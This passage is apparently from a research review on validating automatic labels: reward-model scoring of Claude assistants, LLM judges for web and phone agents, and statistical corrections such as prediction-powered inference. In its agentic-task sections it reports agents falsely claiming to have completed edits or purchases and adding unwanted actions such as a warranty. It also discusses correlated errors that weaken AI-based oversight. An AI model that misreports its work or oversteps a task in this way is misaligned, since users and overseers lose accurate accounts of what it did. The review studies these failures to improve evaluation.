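In the current version of the paper, the search method labelled 5,000 comparisons without human help, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. They then used this reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. In each episode, the assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For comparison, they trained a second assistant using a reward model trained on production-grade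 human labels. A different reward model, which Anthropic had used in producing Claude 4 Opus, then scored both assistants' answers.

On average the two assistants did equally well. The unsupervised assistant scored higher on chat and safety, and the human-supervised one scored higher on mathematics and coding.

The paper's first version reported a more favourable result from a different experiment:

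| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used for the reward model | Nearly 400,000 | 5,000 |
| Base of the reward model | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Base of the assistant | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Training episodes | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| Scoring model | Production reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Production reward model for Claude 4 Opus |
| Unsupervised assistant against its human-supervised rival | Won 60% of head-to-head comparisons | Equal on average, ahead on chat and safety, behind on mathematics and coding |

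The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had trained for much longer and on more data, won 92% of comparisons with the same human-supervised model. That is a lead of 2.44 on the Bradley–Terry scale, while the 60% win rate of the model trained on unsupervised labels is a lead of 0.41. As measured by the scoring model, the gain from unsupervised labels was therefore about a sixth of the gain from full production training.

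The conclusion changed from "unsupervised labels are better" to "unsupervised labels are as good on average, with strengths and weaknesses". The models, amount of data, training length and scoring model also changed, so we can't attribute the new conclusion to any one of them.

Wen and colleagues also tested their reward models on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark similar to RewardBench 2. It consists of pairs of answers in which the better one is fixed in advance. In the first version of their paper, the unsupervised reward model picked the better answer 75.0% of the time and the human-supervised one 72.2%. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 comparisons, the unsupervised reward model reached 79% on average, but the human-supervised one did better. Wen and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because an unsupervised method can use only the knowledge already in the model. They still expect unsupervised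 methods to do better once models are broadly superhuman at the task.

### From a high score to a better assistant

In the abstract of the first version of their paper, Wen and colleagues wrote that the reward model and the assistant both "outperform their human-supervised counterparts". In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post about the same experiment, Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported that "the assistant is preferred by the Claude 3.5 Sonnet preference model". The blog post's wording describes the measurement. Concluding from it that the assistant outperforms its counterpart requires assuming that the scoring model's preferences track quality on these answers and that its mistakes don't favour one of the assistants.

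Preferences track quality better on some kinds of task than on others. The best reward model that Malik and colleagues tested in 2025 chose the right answer out of four 97% of the time on safety questions, but 78% of the time in mathematics and 66% when an answer had to follow a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". Anthropic's production models were not in that test and may be better. If their accuracy varies across tasks in a similar way, their scores deserve less trust on mathematics than on safety.

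The RewardBench results partly check the Claude categories. Most of the reward models that Wen and colleagues trained did little better than chance on a difficult mathematics set and a set of tricky chat questions. The Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. This agrees with the scoring model's results for mathematics, where the assistant trained on human labels also scored higher. For chat, the two measurements conflict. Human labels produced the better reward model for tricky chat questions, but the unsupervised assistant received the higher chat score. Both results could be right, because tricky test questions differ from ordinary conversation. The unsupervised assistant's answers may also score well for reasons unrelated to quality. Answer keys and test suites could help check this for mathematics and coding, but most chat has no equivalent.

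### Shared training and shared blind spots

The second assumption fails if the scoring model shares a mistake with one side of the comparison. In the Claude experiments, a shared mistake could favor either assistant. Anthropic probably trained its production reward models on human preferences much like those used for the human-supervised assistant, though this is an inference. If so, the scoring model shares some preferences with that assistant's reward model, and the unsupervised assistant did well despite them.

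The unsupervised labels, however, reflect a pretrained Claude model's existing concept of helpfulness, and the scoring model was presumably also trained from a pretrained Claude model. If the two pretrained models share a bias, the comparison favours the unsupervised assistant. This too is an inference, and we can't tell from the published scores which effect is larger.

Experiments on open models suggest that a reward model's scores depend partly on the language model it was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on two families of language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. One developer had trained a reward model on each family with the same preference data. When the two models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest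 scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings, and the difference in values persisted.

Training on the same data can also make different reward models more alike. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) measured whether a reward model's preference changes when the prefix changes but the response does not. The base models favoured different prefixes, but their preferences became similar after training on the same comparisons. A researcher who wants an independent scoring model therefore has to check both its base model and its preference data.

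In the experiments in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), one reward model picked the best of several outputs, and other reward models then scored that output. Those from the same pretraining run as the first model overrated the chosen output, so separate fine-tuning on preferences was not enough to make them an independent check.

A reward model can learn the biases of the people whose preferences it is trained on. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models trained on one preference dataset in which certain surface features were more common in the preferred answers. The models often relied on those features more heavily than people did. If the lawyers in JudgmentBench did favour longer documents regardless of content, a reward model trained on their choices would learn to do the same.

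A more capable scoring model won't necessarily solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if both are accurate overall, or if they share a developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

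Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with cheaper models built to make decisions, and found that the two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that distinguishing a shared mistake from a shared right answer usually requires ground truth.

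### The case for using the score

Reward-model scores remain attractive because the alternatives are expensive. The lawyers' time in JudgmentBench cost about $16 per judgement. At that rate, one expert verdict on each of the 250,000 training episodes would cost about $4 million. Cheaper raters would be adequate for ordinary chat, but not for hard tasks.

A trained reward model also gives the same answer essentially the same score every time, while the safety researchers in TASTE agreed with one another barely more often than chance before discussion. The reward model's consistency makes small differences between methods easier to detect, but it holds only within a single trained model. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models with the same base model and training procedure gave different scores to the same answers, and constant offsets could not explain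 all of the disagreement. Reporting only one model's scores omits this source of uncertainty.

The best argument for Wen and colleagues' choice is that developers train their assistants to score well on reward models like these. A production reward model therefore measures something close to what Anthropic's training maximises, which matters if the question is whether unsupervised labels could replace human ones in that training. The scoring model was also different from the reward models used to train the two assistants, so an assistant that had only learned the quirks of its own reward model would not score higher for it, unless the scoring model had the same quirks. Because both assistants answer the same prompts, any constant the scoring model adds to every response to a given prompt cancels out of the comparison.

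This argument applies to answers similar to those the production reward model learned to score. It is weaker for a hard task on which nobody could reliably compare answers.

### When preferences shift

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well reward models trained on a weaker model's labels perform outside their training data. They used the usual weak-to-strong design, in which a small reward model supervises a larger one, and treated the datasets' human or model preferences as the gold labels. They then tested the larger model, without further training, on the original dataset and on others meant to capture the same quality. They used three datasets for helpfulness and three for harmlessness.

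The table shows the share of pairs that Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters ranked correctly. In every row but the last, all training data came from HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the HelpSteer series.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small supervisor | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large student trained on the supervisor's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
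| Large model trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Large model trained on the tested dataset's own gold labels | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

The student beat its supervisor on all three datasets, but on Anthropic Helpful its accuracy was still close to chance. Weak supervision was only part of the reason, because training on gold labels from HelpSteer3 raised accuracy on that dataset to only 61%. Averaged over all the transfers, the student trained in the standard way scored 6.37 points below a model trained on the target dataset's own gold labels. Weak labels accounted for 1.15 points of that gap, and the other 5.22 remained even when the large model was trained on gold labels from the original dataset.

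PGR, the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that a student closes, would have hidden this problem. In one harmlessness experiment with Qwen models, the supervisor scored 87.97% and the ceiling 88.05%. A student trained with an extra term that rewards confident predictions scored 89.20%. Dividing its 1.23-point gain over the supervisor by the 0.08-point gap gives a PGR of about 1,538%. On another harmlessness dataset, the same student did slightly worse than its supervisor.

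Le and colleagues reduced the damage by penalising the student when its internal activations drifted too far from those of the pretrained model. This cut the shortfall due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, but it couldn't remove the shortfall that persists with gold labels. In one transfer between helpfulness datasets, a Qwen student trained this way still scored 2.6 points below its supervisor.

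The datasets differ in several ways, so the experiments can't isolate the cause of the lost accuracy. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. HelpSteer3's preferences come from people, while UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4's ratings, so even UltraFeedback's "gold" labels are a model's judgments. Some of the lost accuracy may reflect real disagreement about what counts as helpful rather than a failure to learn it. In either case, a reward model's accuracy on its own dataset is a poor guide to how well its scores will work as labels on another.

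## How well do automatic labels agree with experts on agentic tasks?

On ordinary phone tasks, the best automatic judges agree with people about 90% of the time, roughly as often as people agree with one another. They do much worse at judging long plans and unwanted side effects. The quality of an automatic label depends largely on whether the judge can see the evidence it needs. A rater can read a chatbot's whole answer, but an agent's trajectory can run to hundreds of steps, and its effects on files or databases may not appear in the record.

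### Why trajectories are hard to label

The most obvious difficulty is that agents' attempts are long. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had annotators label every step of agents' attempts at 305 desktop tasks, spending 5 to 20 hours per task. A model judge is faster, but it may overlook the few screenshots that matter if it receives all of them, and those screenshots may be missing if it receives only the last few.

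The agent's closing message can also contradict what happened. An agent may report that it finished an edit it never saved, and the last screenshot will show the edited text whether or not the file was saved. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the agent's report as a claim to check, for example by reading the saved file.

Some agents do what the user asked but also take actions the user didn't want. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a product and adds an unwanted warranty. No list of criteria written in advance can cover every unwanted action, so the paper's judge checks the trajectory a second time to look for them.

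Pass-or-fail labels handle partial success poorly. An agent that fails at the first of nine stages and one that fails at the ninth may both leave no finished document, so an outcome check gives both zero. Another agent may find the right product and then reach a login page it has no password for. Rosset and colleagues would give that run full marks for process and a fail for outcome, because the agent worked well but the user still has nothing.

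Most tasks also have several valid ways to complete them, and some have several acceptable results. If a user asks for a table through Resy and the agent books it through OpenTable, reasonable people can disagree about whether the agent succeeded.

### Web tasks

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared automatic labels with expert labels on 1,302 trajectories. Four models produced the trajectories on 351 tasks from five benchmarks, with tasks ranging from online shopping to updating records in office software. Six researchers who work on web agents answered three yes-or-no questions about each trajectory: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating the same actions. On a subset that a second annotator also labelled, the two annotators agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

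The team then tested 12 model judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based checks. Precision is the share of trajectories a judge passed that the experts also passed. Recall is the share of trajectories the experts passed that the judge also passed. The table shows results for the rule-based checks and four of the judges.

| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
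| GPT-4o, reading the final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seeing the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, reading the final page as text | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge that reads summaries of page changes | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the trajectories each judge passed were failures according to the experts. The rules passed fewer failures but rejected 44% of the successes. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule marked an agent as failing for naming Acadia National Park in a full sentence, because it accepted only the park's name.

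These two kinds of error push an agent's measured success rate in opposite directions. The measured rate equals the experts' rate times recall, divided by precision. Overall, it is 55.9 / 83.8 = 0.67 times the experts' rate with the rules and 83.1 / 69.8 = 1.19 times with the GPT-4o judge. Success rates on WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of common kinds of website, show that the size of the error also differs between agents.

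| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Claude leads Qwen by 22 points in the expert labels but by only one in the rule-based labels. Both automatic labels also put Qwen ahead of GPT-4o, whereas the experts put GPT-4o 9 points ahead. The percentages fit a set of 78 tasks, so Qwen's lead over GPT-4o is two tasks under the judge and three under the rules. The error for Claude is much larger, with 24 successes under the rules and 43 according to the experts. Multiplying every rule-based score by a constant would not fix this, because the rule-based success rate is 56% of the expert rate for Claude and 89% for Qwen.

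The judges often made mistakes by accepting the agent's false claims. In one case, a user asked for the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only added it to the cart, but the judge recorded a purchase.

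Side effects were even harder to detect. Lù and colleagues tested a GPT-4o mini judge with four combinations of text and screenshots, and its precision on side effects never exceeded 7.2%, so more than nine in ten of its warnings were false alarms. All the models in this benchmark are now old, and newer judges may do better.

Rule-based checks do better when they inspect what an application has stored rather than match the wording of an answer. *OpenComputer* (2026) used programs that read an application's exact state after an agent finished a desktop task. The programs matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 trajectories, while a model judge using the same checklist matched them on 95. The judge agreed with people on 92.2% of individual checklist items, but a task has several items, and one mistake can change the verdict.

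### How much the experts agree

Expert labels also depend on how success is defined. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 trajectories that AgentRewardBench's experts had marked as successful and, using their own guidelines, judged 8 to be failures. If the rest of the dataset is similar, some of the "successful" trajectories that the rules rejected were failures, and the rules' recall is higher than 55.9%.

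Their own judge for web tasks, the Universal Verifier, writes its criteria from the task alone, before it sees the trajectory. It then picks the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and trusts them over the agent's account. The team measured its agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

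Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two raters each pass half the trajectories and agree on 80%, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.6.

On 106 trajectories labelled by outside annotators, the verifier's kappa with the combined human verdict on the outcome was 0.58, while agreement between the annotators was 0.53 to 0.57. The verifier passed 8% of the failures and rejected 31% of the successes. On 140 trajectories labelled by the company's own experts, it passed 1% of the failures, but the team had used those trajectories to develop it, so the outside set is the fairer test.

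People also miss things in long trajectories. After reading the verifier's reasoning, the outside annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute the changes to failures the annotators had overlooked, though some annotators may have deferred to a detailed explanation.

A stricter judge can change published results considerably. WebVoyager, another web benchmark, has its own model judge, which gave a GPT-5 agent a success rate of 90.6%. The Universal Verifier gave the same agent 71.0%, which is probably too low because the verifier rejected about three in ten real successes in the human comparison.

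### Phone tasks

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 trajectories for *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, from four agents working on 289 tasks in 59 Android apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each trajectory. Pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion. In the final labels, 53% of the trajectories were successes.

Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9% across six judging methods, each tested with five models. A deliberately simple judge did best. It receives the task, the agent's actions and 48 screenshots spread evenly across the run, and it scored 90.9% with Gemini 3 Flash and 90.8% with GPT-5-mini. A more elaborate method reached 90.6% with GPT-5-mini, a statistical tie, but used six times as many tokens.

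Judges are more accurate when they see the whole run. With GPT-5-mini, the simple judge's accuracy fell to 83.8% when it saw only the final screenshot. Adding the agent's reasoning to three screenshots raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 1.6 points, so the agent's own account was less harmful than the web examples might suggest.

To find mistakes that did not depend on one method's design, Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at trajectories that at least four of the five more elaborate methods got wrong. The two models they examined failed in opposite ways:

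| Model behind the judges | Successes rejected | Failures passed | Most common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 18 | Relying on the last screenshot; not recognising an unfamiliar sign of success |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7 | 71 | Ignoring a condition such as "nearest"; accepting a half-finished task |

Both models also passed runs in which the final screen looked right but the content was wrong. Their other errors went in different directions, so switching the judge's model could raise or lower an agent's score even if the agent hadn't changed.

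Researchers can also choose which error to reduce by changing the number of votes required. With GPT-5-mini, passing a trajectory when at least three of the six methods voted for success gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%.

That 90% precision isn't directly comparable with the 70% ceiling in AgentRewardBench, because precision also depends on the share of trajectories that succeed. A judge that passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures has 90% precision if half the trajectories succeed, as in the phone data, but 75% if a quarter do, which is close to the share on the three main web benchmarks. Part of the apparent progress since 2025 therefore comes from a higher share of successful trajectories.

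The judges' estimated success rates should also be interpreted cautiously. The most accurate judge ranked 24 agent-benchmark combinations almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. But those combinations mix easy and hard benchmarks, so a judge could get much of the order right by detecting which tasks were hard. The correlation is weaker evidence that the judge can distinguish two similar agents on the same tasks, as comparing elicitation methods requires.

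### Preferences between trajectories

A reward model usually learns from comparisons, so a researcher may want to know which of two trajectories is better rather than whether either succeeded. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark for this kind of comparison. It contains 1,171 pairs of text-only trajectories in which agents plan with tools, recover from tool errors, deal with requests that no available tool fits, or refuse harmful requests.

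Models supplied the gold labels. Three model judges scored each trajectory from 1 to 5 against a rubric, and the team took the median. If the scores differed by two points or more, or the judges disagreed about a serious fault, the case went through another model review, and the team discarded cases that remained unclear. Another judge then compared the two trajectories in each pair directly, and the team kept only the pairs where that judge confirmed the label.

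Two people also chose the better trajectory in 291 of the pairs. The kappa between the two was 0.86 for refusals, 0.81 for requests that no tool fits, 0.75 for error recovery and 0.71 for planning. These figures show that people can judge such pairs consistently, but not how often their choices match the models' labels.

The researchers then tested reward models and general model judges against the gold labels. Guessing would score 50%.

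| Evaluator | Average | Hardest planning pairs | Error recovery | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, judge | 70.0% | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5, judge | 68.5% | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, judge | 67.4% | 60.2% | 68.7% | 57.4% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, reward model | 69.2% | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B), reward model | 66.5% | 61.4% | 75.4% | 56.9% |

Qwen-Plus had the highest average of the evaluators, and the best reward model was less than a point behind. Reward models did well on error recovery, where the trajectory contains explicit error messages, but stayed close to chance on refusals. Several judges preferred agents that made needless tool calls over agents that answered directly. Some also rewarded an agent for repeating a call that had just failed, apparently counting any retry as a recovery.

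Accuracy was stable for inputs below about 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where some evaluators did worse than chance. Judges that read both trajectories together lost the most accuracy, while reward models, which score one trajectory at a time, declined more gradually. However, the result for the longest inputs must come from few pairs, because trajectories averaged under 7,000 tokens in every category and the longest had about 30,000.

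Because the gold labels come from a panel of models, an evaluator that shares the panel's biases will look more accurate than it is. This makes it hard to interpret GPT-5's score of 45.8% on the hardest planning pairs, which is 14 points below that of a model with 4 billion parameters. GPT-5 may be bad at judging plans, or it may have detected faults that the panel missed. With only 73 such pairs, chance could also explain part of the gap. Expert labels for those pairs would help settle the question.

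### Judges that look for evidence

A better prompt won't supply decisive evidence that is missing from the trajectory. Some researchers therefore give the judge tools to open files, query databases or search the web before reaching a verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and finds that the benefit is uneven.

They compared five judges that use tools or several cooperating models with three reward models that only reason. On RM-Bench, a set of paired answers, only one of the five clearly beat the reasoning reward models. On JudgeBench, a similar test, the best of the five scored 66.7% and the best reasoning reward model 67.7%. But a judge can often decide between two answers from their text alone, so You and colleagues say these tests only partly measure a judge's ability to find missing evidence.

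A more direct test comes from Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, who judged the same trajectories using the same model with and without tools. For desktop, file and database tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state, which the judge could then inspect. They report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Tools raised the F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5-mini gained most on PowerPoint tasks, from 45.1 to 76.3, and least on database tasks, from 65.5 to 67.3. Allowing more rounds of tool use helped, but more reasoning did not always help. GPT-5-mini scored 76.0 at medium reasoning effort and 73.8 at high effort.

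These scores still leave a lot of room for error. If half the trajectories are successes, a judge that passes everything gets an F1 of 67 (50% precision and 100% recall). A stronger model can make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without them, which is higher than GPT-5-mini scored with them at its standard low effort.

VeriCUA lets the judge decline to give a verdict. The judge explores the application, writes a list of requirements, and then chooses which files, databases or screens to inspect. It can use the agent's claims to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement is met. Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a judge that only views the trajectory and with a checking program that a model writes for each task, using Gemini 3 Flash throughout.

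| Benchmark | Trajectory judge | Generated program | VeriCUA, all runs | VeriCUA, runs it decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 78.4% | 82.4% | 90.5% | 95.1%, on 82% of runs |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 73.4% | 75.9% | 79.5% | 88.7%, on 78% of runs |

The "all runs" column treats every undecided run as a failure. VeriCUA also halved the share of failures that the trajectory judge passed, from 15.4% to 7.7% on AndroidWorld and from 27.9% to 13.9% on OSWorld. A researcher can send an undecided run to a person instead of accepting a guess.

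However, the gold labels here come from the benchmarks' own checking programs rather than from people, so VeriCUA loses credit if it accepts a valid run that a program wrongly rejects. The comparison may also understate how well judges can work from screenshots. The simple phone judge, using Gemini 3 Flash and no tools, reached 90.9% on different trajectories with human labels.

In the agreement study for *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 trajectories using exactly the same evidence as the judge, including a list of changes to the database. This design tests the judge's reasoning fairly, but it can't reveal mistakes caused by evidence that both the experts and the judge lacked.

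### Which tasks have a usable label

Automatic labels are most reliable for tasks that leave a definite result in a file, a database or a setting, as long as the check reads that result and accepts every valid version of it. For everyday phone tasks, a judge given the whole run mislabels about one run in ten, which is accurate enough to tell a weak agent from a strong one. Labels for web tasks are less reliable, because the best judge either rejects many successes or, with looser criteria, passes many failures.

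Judging is easier with specific criteria. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks that depend on a user's preferences, a model judge agreed with people on 95.7% of individual criteria across 100 trajectories, with a kappa of 0.89. But only one person labelled each trajectory, so there is no rate of agreement between people to compare this with.

A model can now usefully label how far an agent got in a long desktop task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues divided each task in OSWorld-Pro into about nine subgoals, each dependent on the one before. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second human annotator. Judging all 305 tasks cost about $250, or 82 cents per task.

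The same judge was much worse at recognising that a subgoal was impossible, for instance because a menu option did not exist. It scored 61.9 on this, compared with 91.6 for the second annotator. People marked 15.3% of cases as impossible, while the judge marked only 5.1%, and more reasoning made it less likely to call a subgoal impossible. The judge was also much worse than people at deciding whether a single step had made progress, scoring 74.7 against their 94.1. A researcher could therefore use its labels to count completed subgoals, but not to measure whether a new prompt makes an agent better at recognising when to stop.

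Researchers still need human labels, at least on a sample, for side effects, plan quality, and open-ended work such as the two research manuscripts that Kirgis and colleagues sent to experts. The judges tested here mostly decide whether an agent completed a stated task, which is little indication of whether a paper is sound.

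## How can a proxy be validated with only a few trusted labels?

A proxy that mislabels one trajectory in five can still give an accurate success rate, as long as the researcher knows how often it marks failures as successes and successes as failures. To estimate these error rates, the researcher has both the proxy and experts label a random sample of the items under study. A small team might afford a hundred expert labels, and statisticians have several methods for extracting more information from them.

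These methods treat the experts' verdicts as correct, so any mistake the experts share ends up in the corrected figure. Most of them also correct only the average success rate. They don't identify which of the remaining labels are wrong, so they don't produce better labels for training.

### Correcting for known error rates

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it passes, which is the same thing as its recall. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it passes. If the true success rate is s, the judge passes a fraction q of all trajectories:

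q = TPR × s + FPR × (1 − s)

Solving for s gives the corrected success rate:

s = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 passes 60% of an agent's trajectories, the corrected pass rate is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and traces it to a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

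Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge with these error rates overstates true success rates below 75% and understates those above. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time would score 42%, and one that succeeds 95% of the time would score 87%. The judge also understates differences between agents. If a new prompt raises the true success rate by 10 points, the judge's pass rate rises by only 6.

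The denominator, TPR − FPR, is Youden's J, a standard measure of a test's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to success. Because the formula divides by J, every other error grows as the judge gets worse. If a judge passes 60% of successes and 50% of failures, J is 0.1, and an error of one point in its pass rate moves the corrected rate by ten points.

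### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that doesn't need separate error rates and assumes nothing about how the proxy works. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the proxy's average error on the items with expert labels and removes it from the proxy's average on a much larger set:

estimate = mean proxy label + mean of (expert label − proxy label)

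Suppose a judge passes 62% of 1,000 trajectories. The researchers draw another 100 at random from the same agent and tasks, and both the judge and experts label them:

| | Experts: success | Experts: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 45 | 15 |
| Judge: failure | 5 | 35 |

The judge passes 60 of these trajectories and the experts pass 50, so the judge's pass rate is 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points from 62% gives an estimate of 52%.

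This estimate is only slightly more precise than the experts' own figure of 50%. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value through the luck of the sample. For the expert labels alone it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.050, or 5.0 points. For PPI it is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.19 / 100) = 0.046

or 4.6 points. The 0.19 is the variance of the difference between the expert's label and the judge's, who disagree on 20 of the 100 trajectories. That term dominates, and running the judge on more trajectories doesn't reduce it. Even a million judge labels would leave a standard error of 4.4 points.

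*PPI++* (2023), a refinement of PPI, multiplies the judge's labels by a weight, λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. A weight of 0 removes the judge's labels from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased (correct on average over many samples), even if the proxy itself is biased. In this example the best weight is about 0.57.

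| Estimate | Success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 trajectories | 62% | 1.5 points |
| Experts alone, 100 trajectories | 50% | 5.0 points |
| Error-rate correction | 53% | 6.8 points |
| PPI | 52% | 4.6 points |
| PPI with the best weight | 51% | 4.1 points |

The judge's small standard error is misleading because it covers only sampling error, not the judge's bias. The error-rate correction is less precise than using the expert labels alone, because it uses the 100 labels only to estimate TPR and FPR and leaves out the direct evidence that half of the sampled trajectories succeeded.

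Lee and colleagues worked out when that correction gives a more precise estimate than expert labels alone. If a judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, and has labelled an unlimited number of items, it must be right more than about 85% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the correction is more precise when the true success rate is between 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where judging was easier.

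### How many expert labels a judge can save

With the best weight, the 100 expert labels in the example are as informative as 152 would be without the judge. As the number of judge labels grows, this multiplier approaches

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. In the example ρ² is 0.375, so the multiplier can't exceed 1.6. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give an equivalent rule of thumb for planning a study: the number of expert labels needed falls roughly in proportion to ρ². A study that would need 400 expert labels on their own would need about 250 with this judge.

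Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can beat this multiplier under certain conditions. They then proved that ρ² is at most one half, and the multiplier at most 2, whenever

0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the truth ≤ model's success rate

A judge no more accurate than the model it grades can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half. The proof assumes that both kinds of label are yes or no, that the researcher picks the items for expert labelling at random, and that the estimator doesn't model how the labels depend on the prompt. It also treats the judge's agreement rate and the model's success rate as comparable measures of ability, which makes sense if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

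An example shows why the limit is so low. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge grades 90% of the answers correctly, the judge makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers. It could reach that accuracy by passing every answer, which would provide no information. At best, it catches every wrong answer and rejects an equal number of right ones. In that case ρ² is 0.44, and 100 expert labels combined with the judge's labels are as informative as at most 180 expert labels alone.

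High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of trusted labels needed. A judge that passed a random 90% of this model's answers would agree with the truth 82% of the time and have no average bias, but its labels would be useless. In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Dorner and colleagues found multipliers above 2 only when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, the multiplier was always below 2.

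The limit is higher when judging a task is easier than doing it. It rises from 2 to 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model. The best judge of phone tasks is about 91% accurate, with roughly half the runs successful, and could make each expert label worth about three if its errors were evenly split between false passes and false failures. Judges would help much less with comparisons of research proposals. A judge that picks the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, like the best model on TASTE, has a ρ² of about 0.04 and would save four of every hundred expert labels.

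Dorner and colleagues also tried letting the judge report a probability instead of a verdict. This raised the multiplier to slightly above 2 for a model 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for models close to the judge's level or better. Dividing the items into groups and applying PPI within each group also rarely gained more than a factor of two over similarly grouped expert labels.

### Getting more from the same labels

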